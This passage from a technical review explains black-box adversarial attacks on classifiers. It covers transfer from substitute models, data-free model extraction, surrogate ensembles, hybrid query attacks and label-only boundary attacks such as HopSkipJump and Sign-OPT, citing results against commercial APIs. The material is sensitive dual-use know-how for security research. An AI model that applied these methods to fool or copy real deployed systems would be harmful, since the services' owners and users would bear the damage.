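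Simplicity therefore makes a model a better substitute and harder to fool. Simple substitutes kept their advantage when trained on only a fifth of the data, or 1,180 images. Demontis and colleagues repeated the experiment on Android malware and confirmed the main findings. An attacker can't measure how well the substitute's gradient aligns with the target's without access to the target's gradient, but they can choose a strongly regularised substitute.

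*RobustBlack* (2024) notes that published results conflict on whether adversarial examples transfer better when the loss around them is flat.

### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

The gradient gives the best direction in which to change an input, but many others also work. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) calculated how many. Suppose a step of the permitted size along the gradient raises the loss five times as much as the attacker needs. A step of the same size in a direction whose cosine with the gradient is 1/5 then raises it just enough. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so there can be 25 such directions at right angles to one another. More sensitive models have more directions that work, which makes it more likely that two models share some.

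Tramèr and colleagues tested two fully connected MNIST networks using perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 5. They found an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions that fooled the source network, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. Random combinations of these directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. For convolutional networks, an average of 15.18 directions fooled the source, and only 2.24 of them transferred. The 25-dimensional shared space reported in the paper's abstract is therefore the result for the fully connected pair.

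They also measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries. Along the adversarial direction, the source network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the original digit, and another undefended network's boundary was only 0.32 from the source's. A change slightly larger than needed to fool the source will therefore usually cross both boundaries, which would explain why the perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues transferred better once enlarged.

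### Why would two models share a weakness?

The alignment that explains transfer arises partly because models trained on the same task have to respond to the same differences between classes. Tramèr and colleagues tested an attack that uses no substitute. They shifted each 3 and 7 towards the other class by an ℓ2 distance of 4, along the line between the average 3 and the average 7. This cut the accuracy of a linear model from 98.2% to 39%, of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%, and of a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%.

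*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes a more general reason. Images contain patterns that predict the class well on ordinary data, but a tiny change to the image can reverse them. People don't notice these "non-robust features", but a classifier trained only for accuracy will use them. Two models trained on similar data will learn many of the same features, so a change that reverses those features misleads both models.

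"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which each CIFAR-10 training image was altered slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, and was then relabelled as that class. To a person, nearly the whole training set looks mislabelled, with a dog labelled "cat", for example. When the new classes were chosen at random, new networks trained on this set still classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The small alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

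With random classes, a little of that accuracy could come from visible features that the alterations also shifted. Accuracy was still 43.7% in a second version, which rules this out by always moving a given class to the same new class, so that the visible features lead to the wrong answer.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images. Shared features would produce this result, though five designs are a small sample. The explanation isn't complete, however, because Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't use such features. Those examples didn't transfer, and a model couldn't learn the classes from them.

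If shared features cause transfer, models that rely on different features should not share adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues built such a case with a linear and a quadratic model. On ordinary 3s and 7s, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that the pair had opposite signs in 3s and equal signs in 7s. A linear model can't use this pattern, but a quadratic model can, because the product of the two pixels is negative for 3s and positive for 7s. Each model was still easy to fool, but neither model's adversarial examples fooled the other. Adversarial examples therefore don't always transfer, even between accurate, vulnerable models trained on the same data.

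Some recent explanations focus on how a network represents concepts internally. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues note in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) that a network often represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The directions that stand for different concepts then can't all be perpendicular, so a change aimed at one also affects others. In small synthetic networks, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the models' arrangements of these directions became more similar. Their attacks also closely matched the theoretically best perturbation, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97, but this is weaker evidence because the networks were linear and that perturbation follows the gradient of the difference between two class scores. They present the mechanism as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and as a complement to the account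 of Ilyas and colleagues. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) goes further and reinterprets the relabelling experiment, arguing that the alterations encode interfering combinations of useful circuits.

Experiments on larger models also suggest that transfer depends on what the two models have learned. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), examples made on ordinary networks transfer well to close relatives, such as from DenseNet121 to DenseNet201, because the two extract very similar features. Examples made on adversarially trained networks transfer more broadly, which the paper attributes to those networks' reliance on more meaningful parts of the image. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depended heavily on the particular pair of detectors and was strongly associated with shared pretraining.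 A shared backbone architecture mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. The study didn't measure gradients, so it provides only indirect evidence for gradient alignment.

All these accounts concern how often examples fool another model on average. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular example would fool an unseen target. This matters to an attacker for whom a failed attempt would have serious consequences.

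### Transfer between different types of model

In their 2016 transfer study, Papernot and colleagues compared five types of classifier on MNIST: neural networks, logistic regression, linear support vector machines, decision trees and nearest neighbours. They made examples directly on each model, so the results don't depend on how well a substitute imitates a target.

To measure transfer between models of the same type, they split the 50,000 training images into five separate sets of 10,000 and trained one model of each type on each set. They then altered the 10,000 test images to mislead each of the 25 models, using ε = 0.3 for the fast gradient sign method, and tested the altered images on the other four models of the same type. More than 94% of the examples transferred between logistic regressions, and at least 49% transferred between neural networks. Support vector machines and nearest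 neighbours were more resistant.

The first-order account plausibly explains the gap. Logistic regressions trained on similar data end up with similar weights, so their gradients have mostly the same signs. Neural networks trained on similar data can end up with quite different solutions, and their gradients also change from one input to another.

To measure transfer between types, Papernot and colleagues trained one model of each type on all 50,000 images. They used ε = 0.25 for the neural network, the logistic regression and a smoothed, differentiable version of nearest neighbours. For the support vector machine, they used perturbations with a matching average ℓ1 norm. Examples made on the logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91.43% of the time. Both models are linear, so good alignment is again a likely reason.

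The neural network was the hardest model to fool. It misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples, depending on the model they were made on. That range appears to include examples made on the network itself, in which case the highest rate for transfer from another type of model could be lower. The examples made on the decision tree were also changed much less than the rest, with an average ℓ1 norm of 1.05% instead of 11.5%, which may partly explain the low end. Even so, an attacker who expects the target to be a neural network has good reason to use one as the substitute.

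Combining different models gave limited protection. An ensemble in which all five voted still misclassified 44.14% of the examples made on the logistic regression.

### Where the derivation stops

The decision tree was the most vulnerable target in the 2016 study, but the formula does not account for this. A decision tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the formula gives a rise of zero for every substitute and every ε. Alignment is undefined because computing it would require dividing by zero.

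The two-feature tree from the start labels P = (0.48, 0.30) as A. With ε = 0.1, if the substitute's gradient is positive on x1, the attack moves P to x1 = 0.58, across the threshold at 0.5. The second feature becomes 0.20 or 0.40, and the tree's label changes to B either way. If the substitute's gradient is negative on x1, x1 falls to 0.38 and the label stays A. The result depends on how far P is from the threshold and on which side, which the formula doesn't capture because the tree's gradient at P contains neither fact.

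Demontis and colleagues saw the same thing in random forests trained on images of 8s and 9s. Small changes made on other models easily fooled the forests. One tree tested whether one pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An ℓ2 attack changes almost every pixel, so it is likely to cross some threshold on every path through a tree. The forests were much more robust on the malware data, where the attack could change only a few features.

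## Can a substitute be trained with less data, and does it help to keep querying the target?

The attack on MetaMind started from 150 real digits, used a single substitute, and altered the images without further feedback from the target. Researchers have since trained substitutes without collecting real images, attacked many substitutes at once, and kept querying the target when an example failed to transfer. Training without real images used to take millions of queries, but recent methods mostly avoid this by using a model already trained on images other people collected. Further querying usually helps, though the best-tested methods need the target's probabilities, not just its labels.

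### Training without real images

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DaST*, replaced the starting images with a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into an image. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The generator produces a batch of images.
2. The attacker sends them to the target and records its answers.
3. The attacker adjusts the substitute to match those answers.
4. The attacker adjusts the generator to produce images on which substitute and target disagree.

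The substitute learns little from an image on which the two models already agree, so step 4 moves the queries to places where the substitute is still wrong. If d measures the disagreement, the substitute's training minimises d, while the generator's training minimises

e^(−d) + 0.2·C.

The first term falls as disagreement grows. The second prevents the generator from producing only a few kinds of image, which would leave the substitute without training examples for the other classes. The attacker picks a class at random for each image, and C is large when the substitute doesn't classify the image as that class. Using the target's classification would be better, but the attacker can't compute gradients through the target.

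Zhou and colleagues tested the label-only version on an MNIST classifier hosted on Microsoft's Azure service. After 20 million queries, they altered test digits by an average ℓ2 distance of 4.72, and the target misclassified 98.35% of them. When they used a substitute trained on the real MNIST training images instead, the target misclassified only 66.25%.

This target was an easy one, the example model from an Azure tutorial, which had an accuracy of 91.93%. Against a network that Zhou and colleagues trained themselves, the label-only attack succeeded 64.61% of the time, compared with 85.70% for an attack using a substitute trained on real digits. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 28.42% and 59.18%.

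The number of queries is a bigger drawback. In the same paper, a boundary-based attack fooled the Azure model every time with changes of similar size, using about 671 queries per image. At that rate, 20 million queries would produce nearly 30,000 adversarial examples, so training the substitute makes sense only for an attacker who wants more examples than that. The algorithm's stopping rule also uses the substitute's accuracy, which an attacker can measure only with labelled real images.

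Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, used a similar contest against targets that return probabilities. They estimated the target's gradient from queries to train the generator. With 20 million queries, their substitute reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.5% for the target. They did not measure how often adversarial examples transferred.

Their other experiments suggest that an attacker has little reason to train a generator if similar images are available or the task is easy. When they queried the same kind of target with images from CIFAR-100, a related collection with different classes, the substitute reached 93.5%. With MNIST digits, it reached only 37.2%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a substitute trained with random noise reached over 84%, which Truong and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the task.

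Twenty million queries amount to 400 for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. According to *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of model-stealing experiments, attacks that send millions of artificial queries typically use at least 100 per training image, while most other attacks use no more than one.

### Borrowing a generator

Later methods don't estimate the target's gradient. In one approach, described in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025), the attacker trains several substitutes to match the target and trains the generator to find images on which the substitutes disagree. The attacker owns all these models and can compute their gradients exactly. According to *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023), another method extended this kind of extraction to targets that return only labels, but it trained on a synthetic set of coloured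 shapes and so wasn't strictly data-free.

These methods still have what *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) calls a cold start. An untrained generator produces noise, so the attacker wastes thousands of queries before the generator produces anything meaningful. *DiMEx* avoids this by starting from a pretrained diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps.

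Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, also use a public image generator. They give it prompts such as "a photo of a church", one for each of the target's classes, and train the substitute on the resulting images. They query the target only after this training, sending it some of the images once each, and then retrain the substitute on the labels it returns.

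On CIFAR-10, the substitute trained by Shi and colleagues classified 80.6% of test images correctly before the first query. After 200,000 queries, its accuracy was 87.86%, compared with 93% for the target. In a comparison using 150,000 label-only queries, its adversarial examples fooled the target 70.79% of the time. The rate was 11.94% for the method of Zhou and colleagues and 19.54% for that of Truong and colleagues, but both methods were designed to use many more queries. The 98.68% success rate in the abstract of Shi and colleagues doesn't come from these CIFAR-10 results.

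Since the substitute gains most of its accuracy before the attacker queries the target, this attack is closer to using an independently trained model than to imitating the target. The attacker collects no images, but the diffusion model was trained on a great many, and the attacker must know the names of the target's classes. The attack should work best when those classes are everyday objects. Truong and colleagues argue that the most valuable targets are often those for which similar data is hardest to find. A diffusion model that generates ordinary photographs may not help much against such targets.

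Oliynyk and colleagues report that a simple diffusion-based method with 10,000 queries copied its target about as well as earlier data-free attacks that used millions. This supports the claim that a pretrained generator reduces the number of queries needed, although they didn't test adversarial examples.

### Attacking many substitutes at once

An attack on a single substitute may exploit a weakness that no other model has. To reduce this risk, the attacker can look for one change that misleads several substitutes f1, …, fT at once, by minimising their average loss for a chosen wrong class y′:

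(1/T)·[ J(f1(x*), y′) + … + J(fT(x*), y′) ],  with ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, compare this to ordinary machine learning, with the substitutes as training data and the target as the test. They took 64 publicly available ImageNet classifiers (ImageNet is a large collection of photographs) and used random subsets of them as substitutes, without querying the target at all. They altered 100 images with ε = 8/255, aiming for five chosen classes, and tested them on seven other classifiers. The success rate roughly followed

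success rate = α·log T + C,

where α and C depend on the target and the chosen class. Each doubling of the number of substitutes therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from one substitute to two helps as much as going from 32 to 64. The rule must fail eventually, because no success rate can exceed 100%.

The paper reports a gain of over 30% against image classifiers. If that means 30 percentage points from increasing the number of substitutes from one to 64, each of the six doublings adds about five points on average. In a separate comparison on three of the targets, the strongest attack caused 58% to 79% of the images to be classified as a car or a ship. The paper doesn't give the number of substitutes used in that comparison.

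A simple model shows why numbers help. Suppose every classifier's gradient has length 1 and consists of a part that all classifiers share and a part of its own, with all these parts perpendicular to each other. If the shared part makes up a tenth of the squared length, the gradients of any two classifiers have a cosine of 0.1. Averaging T substitutes keeps the shared part and shrinks the rest, so the cosine between the average and the target's gradient is

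0.1 / √(0.1 + 0.9/T).

This gives 0.10 for one substitute, 0.18 for four, 0.25 for 16 and 0.30 for 64. It can never exceed 0.32, however many substitutes the attacker uses, because the part unique to the target can be found only by querying the target.

In practice, Liu and colleagues found that when they averaged the gradients of up to 30 substitutes, the average shrank towards zero and the attack stopped making progress. They conjecture that the gradients of ordinary networks point in largely random directions and cancel out. The logarithmic rule held only for methods that reduce the conflict between gradients, for example by favouring directions that the substitutes' gradients share. Plain averaging also improved with more substitutes, but not as much.

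Computing gradients for dozens of networks also takes time and memory. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reduces both by attacking only some of the substitutes at each step and varying which ones. Using two of four substitutes at a time cut memory use from 18.4 to 11.2 GB, with an average success rate of 44.4%, compared with 45.2% for all four.

### Starting from a failed transfer

Hybrid attacks use substitutes first and then correct the result with queries. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019), Suya, Chi and colleagues attack a few local models, send the resulting image to the target, and stop if it fools the target. If it doesn't, they use it as the starting point for an attack that estimates the target's gradient from the probabilities it returns. The search must stay within ε of the original image, not of the starting point.

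The table shows the results with AutoZOOM, which estimates the gradient by querying the target along random directions. The perturbation size was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for the other datasets. On the three ordinary targets, the attacker had to make the target output its least likely class. The last row is for a network trained to resist adversarial examples, where any wrong class counted as a success.

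| Target | Direct transfer rate | Success, original start → hybrid | Queries per adversarial example | The same, without direct transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 62.8% | 91.3% → 98.9% | 1,610 → 282 | 3,248 → 770 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | 92.9% → 98.2% | 1,203 → 276 | 2,143 → 781 |
| ImageNet | 3.4% | 95.4% → 98.0% | 44,354 → 30,089 | 45,166 → 31,174 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 10.1% | 64.3% → 65.3% | 2,632 → 2,532 | 3,117 → 2,997 |

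Some of the saving comes from examples that transfer immediately and need only one query. The last column excludes these, and the saving is still large for the three ordinary targets. An example that fails to fool the target is therefore often still a better starting point than the original image. On ImageNet, where almost nothing transferred directly, nearly all the saving came from better starting points.

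The hybrid barely helped against the robust network, because the local models were ordinary. When Suya and colleagues replaced them with robustly trained models, the direct transfer rate rose from 10.1% to 40.7%, and the hybrid needed 20.5% fewer queries than the original attack. They suggest ordinary and robust networks rely on different features. Robust substitutes worked much worse against the ordinary CIFAR-10 target, so an attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained may have to try both kinds of substitute.

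They also tried retraining the local models on the answers collected during the attack. On MNIST, this raised the transfer rate from 60.6% to as much as 77.9%, but on CIFAR-10 it cut the rate from 65.6% to 33.4% or less. They suspect that the queries, which cluster around a few images, make poor training data for CIFAR-10.

In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, such clustering helps the attacker. The method trains the substitute on noisy copies of the images the attacker wants to alter, using the target's raw class scores, and checks each attempted change against the target. For 100 MNIST digits with 2,100 copies of each, the average ℓ2 change was 1.57, compared with 3.10 without the noise and 1.25 with full access to the target. This is consistent with the results of Suya and colleagues, who measured transfer on new images, whereas this substitute only has to be accurate near the images it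 was trained on.

An attacker can also use the target's responses to adjust an ensemble of substitutes. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) does this by changing the weights of about 20 substitutes, so the attacker searches over about 20 numbers instead of every pixel in the image. The paper reports successful attacks towards a chosen class with an average of three queries. *RobustBlack* describes a related method, TREMBA, which uses substitutes to train a generator of perturbations and then queries the target to search over the generator's inputs.

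### Why feedback repairs a poor substitute

The linear example from the previous section shows how queries can correct a substitute. There, the substitute with weights (−1, −4, 2) moved the input from (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.5, 0.4), which left the target's score, 3x1 − 2x2 + x3 − 1.2, at 0.3. If the target returns its score, the attacker sees that the attack has had no effect and can reverse the changes one at a time:

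| Reversed change | New input | Target's score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) | −0.3 | B |
| x2 | (0.7, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.7 | A |
| x3 | (0.7, 0.5, 0.6) | 0.5 | A |

Three queries reveal which sign was wrong, and the attack then works as well as one made with the target's own gradient.

An image has too many features to test one by one, so attackers test random directions that change all of them together. With 3,072 features, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically only about 0.018, positive or negative. Without feedback, these steps cancel on average, but a query shows whether to move forwards or backwards along the direction, so every step helps a little and the gains add up.

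Truong and colleagues found good evidence that the sign of the gradient estimate matters most. Their generator learned from just one random direction per estimate, even though such estimates are very inaccurate. When they reversed the estimate's sign at random half the time, the substitute's accuracy never rose above 20%.

This also explains why a better starting point saves queries, since fewer small steps remain. Using the substitute's gradient to guide the search itself is harder. Suya and colleagues found that their local models' gradients were almost perpendicular to the target's, so they didn't pursue the idea. They mention that another group succeeded with it in attacks where any wrong class counts as success, but they leave open whether it helps in attacks towards a chosen class.

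Direct transfer rates exceed 60% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 even though the two models' gradients are nearly perpendicular. By the first-order formula, a small positive alignment can be enough if the target's gradient is large. Suya and colleagues also suggest that gradients are noisy, in which case comparing them at single points could understate how well the models agree over a whole attack.

In the table above, an attacker can detect the wrong sign from the label alone only because the input is so close to the boundary that reversing one sign moves it across. An attacker who sees only labels therefore learns most from queries near the boundary.

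### Where image classifiers stand

By 2026, an attacker with enough ready-made substitutes could fool many undefended image classifiers without querying them first. When any wrong class counted as a success, Liu and colleagues had to limit each pixel's change to two of its 255 brightness steps (ε = 2/255) to see the effect of adding substitutes, because larger changes easily pushed the success rate to 100%.

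Results still depend heavily on the target. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, an attack that used four substitutes fooled two convolutional networks 78.9% and 77.8% of the time. It fooled two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, only 29.9% and 33.9% of the time.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) states that transfer attacks had no standardised benchmark and proposes one. Until researchers adopt a common test, a higher success rate in one paper than in another may reflect an easier target, a larger ε or better-matched substitutes.

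The usual tests may also favour the attacker. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) argues that the usual evaluation of transfer attacks relies on an assumption that violates the black-box setting, and proposes tests in which the attacker has no prior knowledge of the target. Shared training data is one advantage a real attacker might lack. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the substitutes and targets were all trained on ImageNet, so the results are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work against a company's classifier trained on private images.

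## How do attacks that follow the decision boundary work?

A boundary-based attack needs no substitute model. The attacker starts from an input that the target labels differently from the original input, then moves it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. Because the attack uses only the target's labels, it works on any classifier, including a decision tree. On trees, however, it can end with a change many times larger than necessary.

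### A random walk

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from random pixels, redrawn if the target happens to give them the original label. An attacker who wants a particular wrong class starts from a real image of that class instead. Each round then has three steps:

1. Add a little random noise to the current image, and rescale the result so that its distance from the original stays the same.
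2. Query the target. If it returns the original label, discard the new image and draw again.
3. Otherwise, move the new image slightly towards the original and query again. Keep it if the label is still wrong.

The attacker adjusts both step sizes during the attack. A smooth boundary looks flat close up, so about half of all small sideways steps from a point on it stay on the adversarial side. If far fewer than half succeed, the boundary bends noticeably within one step, so the attacker takes smaller steps. The attacker also shortens the step towards the original when it fails too often, and the attack has converged once that step is close to zero.

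The walk is slow, taking an average of 1.2 million queries per image to converge on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. Most of those queries refine the image in ways that a person would not notice. In one example, about 10,000 queries were enough to produce an image that people see as a cat and the network labels as a Dalmatian.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial Clarifai models, one for brand names and one for celebrities, using only the top name each returned. A few images needed changes as small as those that fool ImageNet networks, where the mean squared change per pixel is about 10⁻⁷. Most needed 0.001 to 0.01, which makes the typical change to a pixel 100 to 300 times larger.

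### Using the rejected steps

The Boundary Attack discards its failed sideways steps, although each one shows a direction that leads back to the original label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses both successes and failures to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

Let z be a point on the boundary. The attacker draws B random directions u1, …, uB of length 1, moves a short distance r from z in each, and queries the target. Write φ = +1 if the label is wrong and φ = −1 if it is the original one. The estimate is

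v = (1/B)·[ φ(z + r·u1)·u1 + … + φ(z + r·uB)·uB ].

The attack keeps each direction that leads to a wrong label and reverses any that lead back to the original label. All of them then point away from the original class, and their average is roughly at right angles to the boundary. If z lies slightly to one side of the boundary, most of the classifier's answers are the same and the estimate becomes noisier. Chen and colleagues reduce this noise by subtracting the average φ from each answer.

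Round t of the attack, known as HopSkipJump, goes as follows:

1. Search the line between the current image and the original for the boundary, halving the interval with each query.
2. Estimate v there with 100·√t queries, taking r as the distance from the original divided by the number of features.
3. Step in the direction v by the distance from the original divided by √t. Halve the step until the label is wrong.

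Stepping away from the boundary moves the attacker farther from the original, but the next binary search then finds a boundary point closer to the original than the last one. Suppose the original is at (0, 0), every point above height 1 has a wrong label, and the current point is (1, 1), at a distance of 1.41. The attacker steps straight up by 1.41 to (1, 2.41). The line from there back to the original crosses the boundary at (0.41, 1), which is 1.08 from the original. The next round reduces the distance to 1.03, and the minimum possible is 1.

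The binary search assumes that the same query always gets the same answer. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the method to classifiers whose answers vary at random.

### Searching over directions

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, turn the problem into one of choosing a direction. For a direction θ, let

g(θ) = min { λ > 0 : f(x + λ·θ/‖θ‖) ≠ f(x) }.

For a direction θ, g(θ) is the distance from the original input x to the first label change in that direction. The smallest value of g over all directions is the size of the minimal perturbation, measured here in the ℓ2 norm. The label changes abruptly, but g usually changes gradually as θ turns, so an attacker can lower it step by step.

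To measure g(θ) for the first time, the attacker queries points at regular intervals along the ray until the label changes, then locates the boundary by binary search. For example, the two-feature tree from the start of the report assigns label A to the point P = (0.48, 0.30). With intervals of 0.05, the first query to the right is (0.53, 0.30), which the tree labels B, so the boundary is within 0.05 of P. A query at a distance of 0.025 returns B and one at 0.0125 returns A, so the boundary lies between them. Further halving of the interval converges on 0.02.

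To find a better direction, the attacker adds a small random vector βu to θ, measures g again, and estimates the gradient of g as

[ g(θ + βu) − g(θ) ] / β · u.

Cheng and colleagues used β = 0.005, averaged the gradient estimate over 20 random vectors, and then moved θ in the direction opposite to the average. Later papers call the method the OPT attack. Its weakness is that it needs many queries, because every value of g requires a binary search.

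### One query per direction

Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) observed in *Sign-OPT* that the attacker only needs to know whether g, the distance to the boundary, rises or falls, not by how much. One query can show this. The attacker already knows g(θ), so they query the point at that distance in the new direction θ + βu. If the classifier mislabels the point, the boundary is closer in the new direction and the sign is −1; otherwise, the boundary is further away and the sign is +1.

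Multiplying each random vector by its sign and adding the results gives a rough estimate of the gradient. Cheng and colleagues used 200 vectors per estimate, with one query for each. The older method used only 20 vectors but needed a binary search for each, which took tens of queries.

*ADBA* (2024) extends the idea to directions in which the attacker doesn't know the exact distance to the boundary. The attacker queries two directions at the same distance, and if only one query returns a wrong label, that direction is better. From P, a query 0.2 to the right returns the wrong label, B, and a query 0.2 upwards returns A, so the attacker can choose right after two queries, without measuring the distance to the boundary in either direction.

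The table shows how quickly three of these attacks shrank the change to the image in experiments by Chen and colleagues. Each figure is the median ℓ2 distance from the original image when any wrong class counts as success.

| Target | Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 1,000 | 6.14 | 6.79 | 2.46 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 20,000 | 1.50 | 2.07 | 1.48 |
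| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

HopSkipJump's advantage is largest when queries are scarce. On MNIST, it has almost disappeared by 20,000 queries.

The ranking of the two older attacks is less certain. In the table, the Boundary Attack does better than the OPT attack on all three targets at 20,000 queries. In Cheng and colleagues' 2018 experiments, the OPT attack reached an average distance of 1.19 on MNIST after about 23,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed about 60,000 to reach 1.12.

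Sign-OPT did better on ImageNet, reaching an average distance of 2.99 after 30,000 queries, compared with 17.40 for the Boundary Attack and 16.77 for the OPT attack. In the same 2019 paper, Cheng and colleagues found Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump about equally efficient, though HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first and Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a smaller change.

### The experiment on boosted trees

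Computing g(θ) requires only labels, so Cheng and colleagues also tried the OPT attack on gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. They trained one model on MNIST, with 98.09% accuracy, and another on HIGGS, a two-class particle physics dataset. The HIGGS model had an AUC of 0.8457, which is the probability that it ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other.

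| Dataset | Average queries | Average ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 4,229 | 0.3458 |
| HIGGS | 11,139 | 0.2179 |
| HIGGS | 29,598 | 0.1704 |
| MNIST | 5,125 | 0.6113 |
| MNIST | 11,858 | 0.5576 |
| MNIST | 32,230 | 0.5505 |

On an MNIST neural network, the same attack only reduced the perturbation to 1.011 after 126,486 queries. The boosted trees were therefore easier to fool than the network, although both classified digits well. An attack can only overestimate the minimal perturbation, so the trees are at least as vulnerable as measured.

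It is harder to tell how vulnerable the classifiers are. On MNIST, nearly tripling the queries from 11,858 to 32,230 reduced the distance to the original image by only about 1%. Either the attack had almost reached the minimum distance, or it had got stuck at a larger one.

### How a tree traps the search

The two-feature tree shows how an attack can get stuck. It labels two separate rectangles B, one at the top left (x1 ≤ 0.5, x2 > 0.7) and one at the bottom right (x1 > 0.5, x2 ≤ 0.4). From P, the first rectangle is 0.40 away, straight up, and the second is 0.02 away, to the right. The table shows what happens as the attacker turns from one direction to the other.

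| Direction from P | Angle from vertical | Distance to the first label change |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), straight up | 0° | 0.400 |
| (0.04, 1) | 2.3° | 0.4003 |
| (δ, 1), with δ from 0.05 to 0.2 | 2.9° to 11.3° | No change inside the unit square |
| (0.25, 1) | 14.0° | 0.082 |
| (1, 1) | 45° | 0.028 |
| (1, 0), straight right | 90° | 0.020 |

With δ between 0.05 and 0.2, the ray crosses the threshold x1 = 0.5 at a point where x2 is between 0.4 and 0.7. It goes directly from one A rectangle into the other and then leaves the square. If an attacker starts with the upward direction and turns slightly to the right, the distance to the boundary increases a little, and then the ray no longer meets the boundary. Turning slightly to the left also increases the distance, so a local search stays at 0.40, which is 20 times the minimum.

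All the attacks described above can get stuck this way. With β = 0.005, the OPT attack typically turns the direction by about 0.3° when it estimates a gradient, far too little to cross a gap of more than 8°. HopSkipJump, with a sampling radius below 0.02, estimates that the boundary's normal points straight up. It steps upwards from (0.48, 0.70), and the binary search returns it to the same point. From that point, the Boundary Attack would need a sideways jump of at least 0.49 to land in the other B rectangle, which is more than the distance to P.

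For Sign-OPT, larger turns wouldn't help much either. Suppose the attacker tries the direction (0.25, 1), where the boundary is 0.082 away. They query (0.58, 0.69), the point at the old distance of 0.40. The ray has passed through a corner of the bottom-right B rectangle and come out again, so the tree returns A. The attacker wrongly concludes that the boundary is further away in this direction. The same error occurs for every direction between about 11° and 75° from vertical, although the boundary is closer in all of them. The single query gives the right sign only if the ray doesn't cross into another class and back before reaching the queried point.

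Measuring g from scratch can fail for the same reason. Along (0.25, 1), the label is B for a stretch of only 0.02. An attacker who queries every 0.04 skips over it and finds no label change. A finer grid fixes this but takes more queries. Labels are enough to measure g(θ) for any classifier, but the spacing of the queries limits how reliable the measurement is.

Cheng and colleagues argued in 2018 that g stays continuous even when the classifier is not, and illustrated this with boosted trees on two features. The small tree is a counterexample. Its g rises to 0.4005, has no finite value across the gap, and then resumes at 0.102.

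In two dimensions, an attacker can easily escape the trap by starting again. About 46% of all directions from P lead first to the nearer B rectangle, and Sign-OPT starts from the best of 100 random directions. A forest with hundreds of features can divide its inputs into a vast number of boxes, each with its own nearest point, and 100 random directions will sample few of them. An attacker with access to the whole model could instead move between neighbouring combinations of leaves, as in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020).

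### How often does this happen on real trees?

In *BOSH*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019) ran Sign-OPT on an MNIST image from many random starting directions. On a neural network, about 400 runs ended at distances between 1.36 and 1.55. On boosted trees, the results ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so an unlucky start could triple the size of the change. This is direct evidence of the trap, but from a single image.

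Their remedy is to keep a pool of directions. The attacker starts with 30, improves each for a while, discards the worst, and replaces them with new ones drawn from the parts of the space where earlier directions did well. On an MNIST network, this reduced Sign-OPT's average distance from 1.07 to 0.91 but raised the number of queries from about 25,000 to 252,000. Running Sign-OPT from 100 random starts gave the same distance but took 2.6 million queries.

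Xiao and colleagues then applied the pool to the OPT attack on boosted trees. The average distance fell by 39% on HIGGS, from 0.169 to 0.103, and by 24% on MNIST, from 0.952 to 0.722. At least that much of the original distance was therefore due to the search rather than the trees' robustness.

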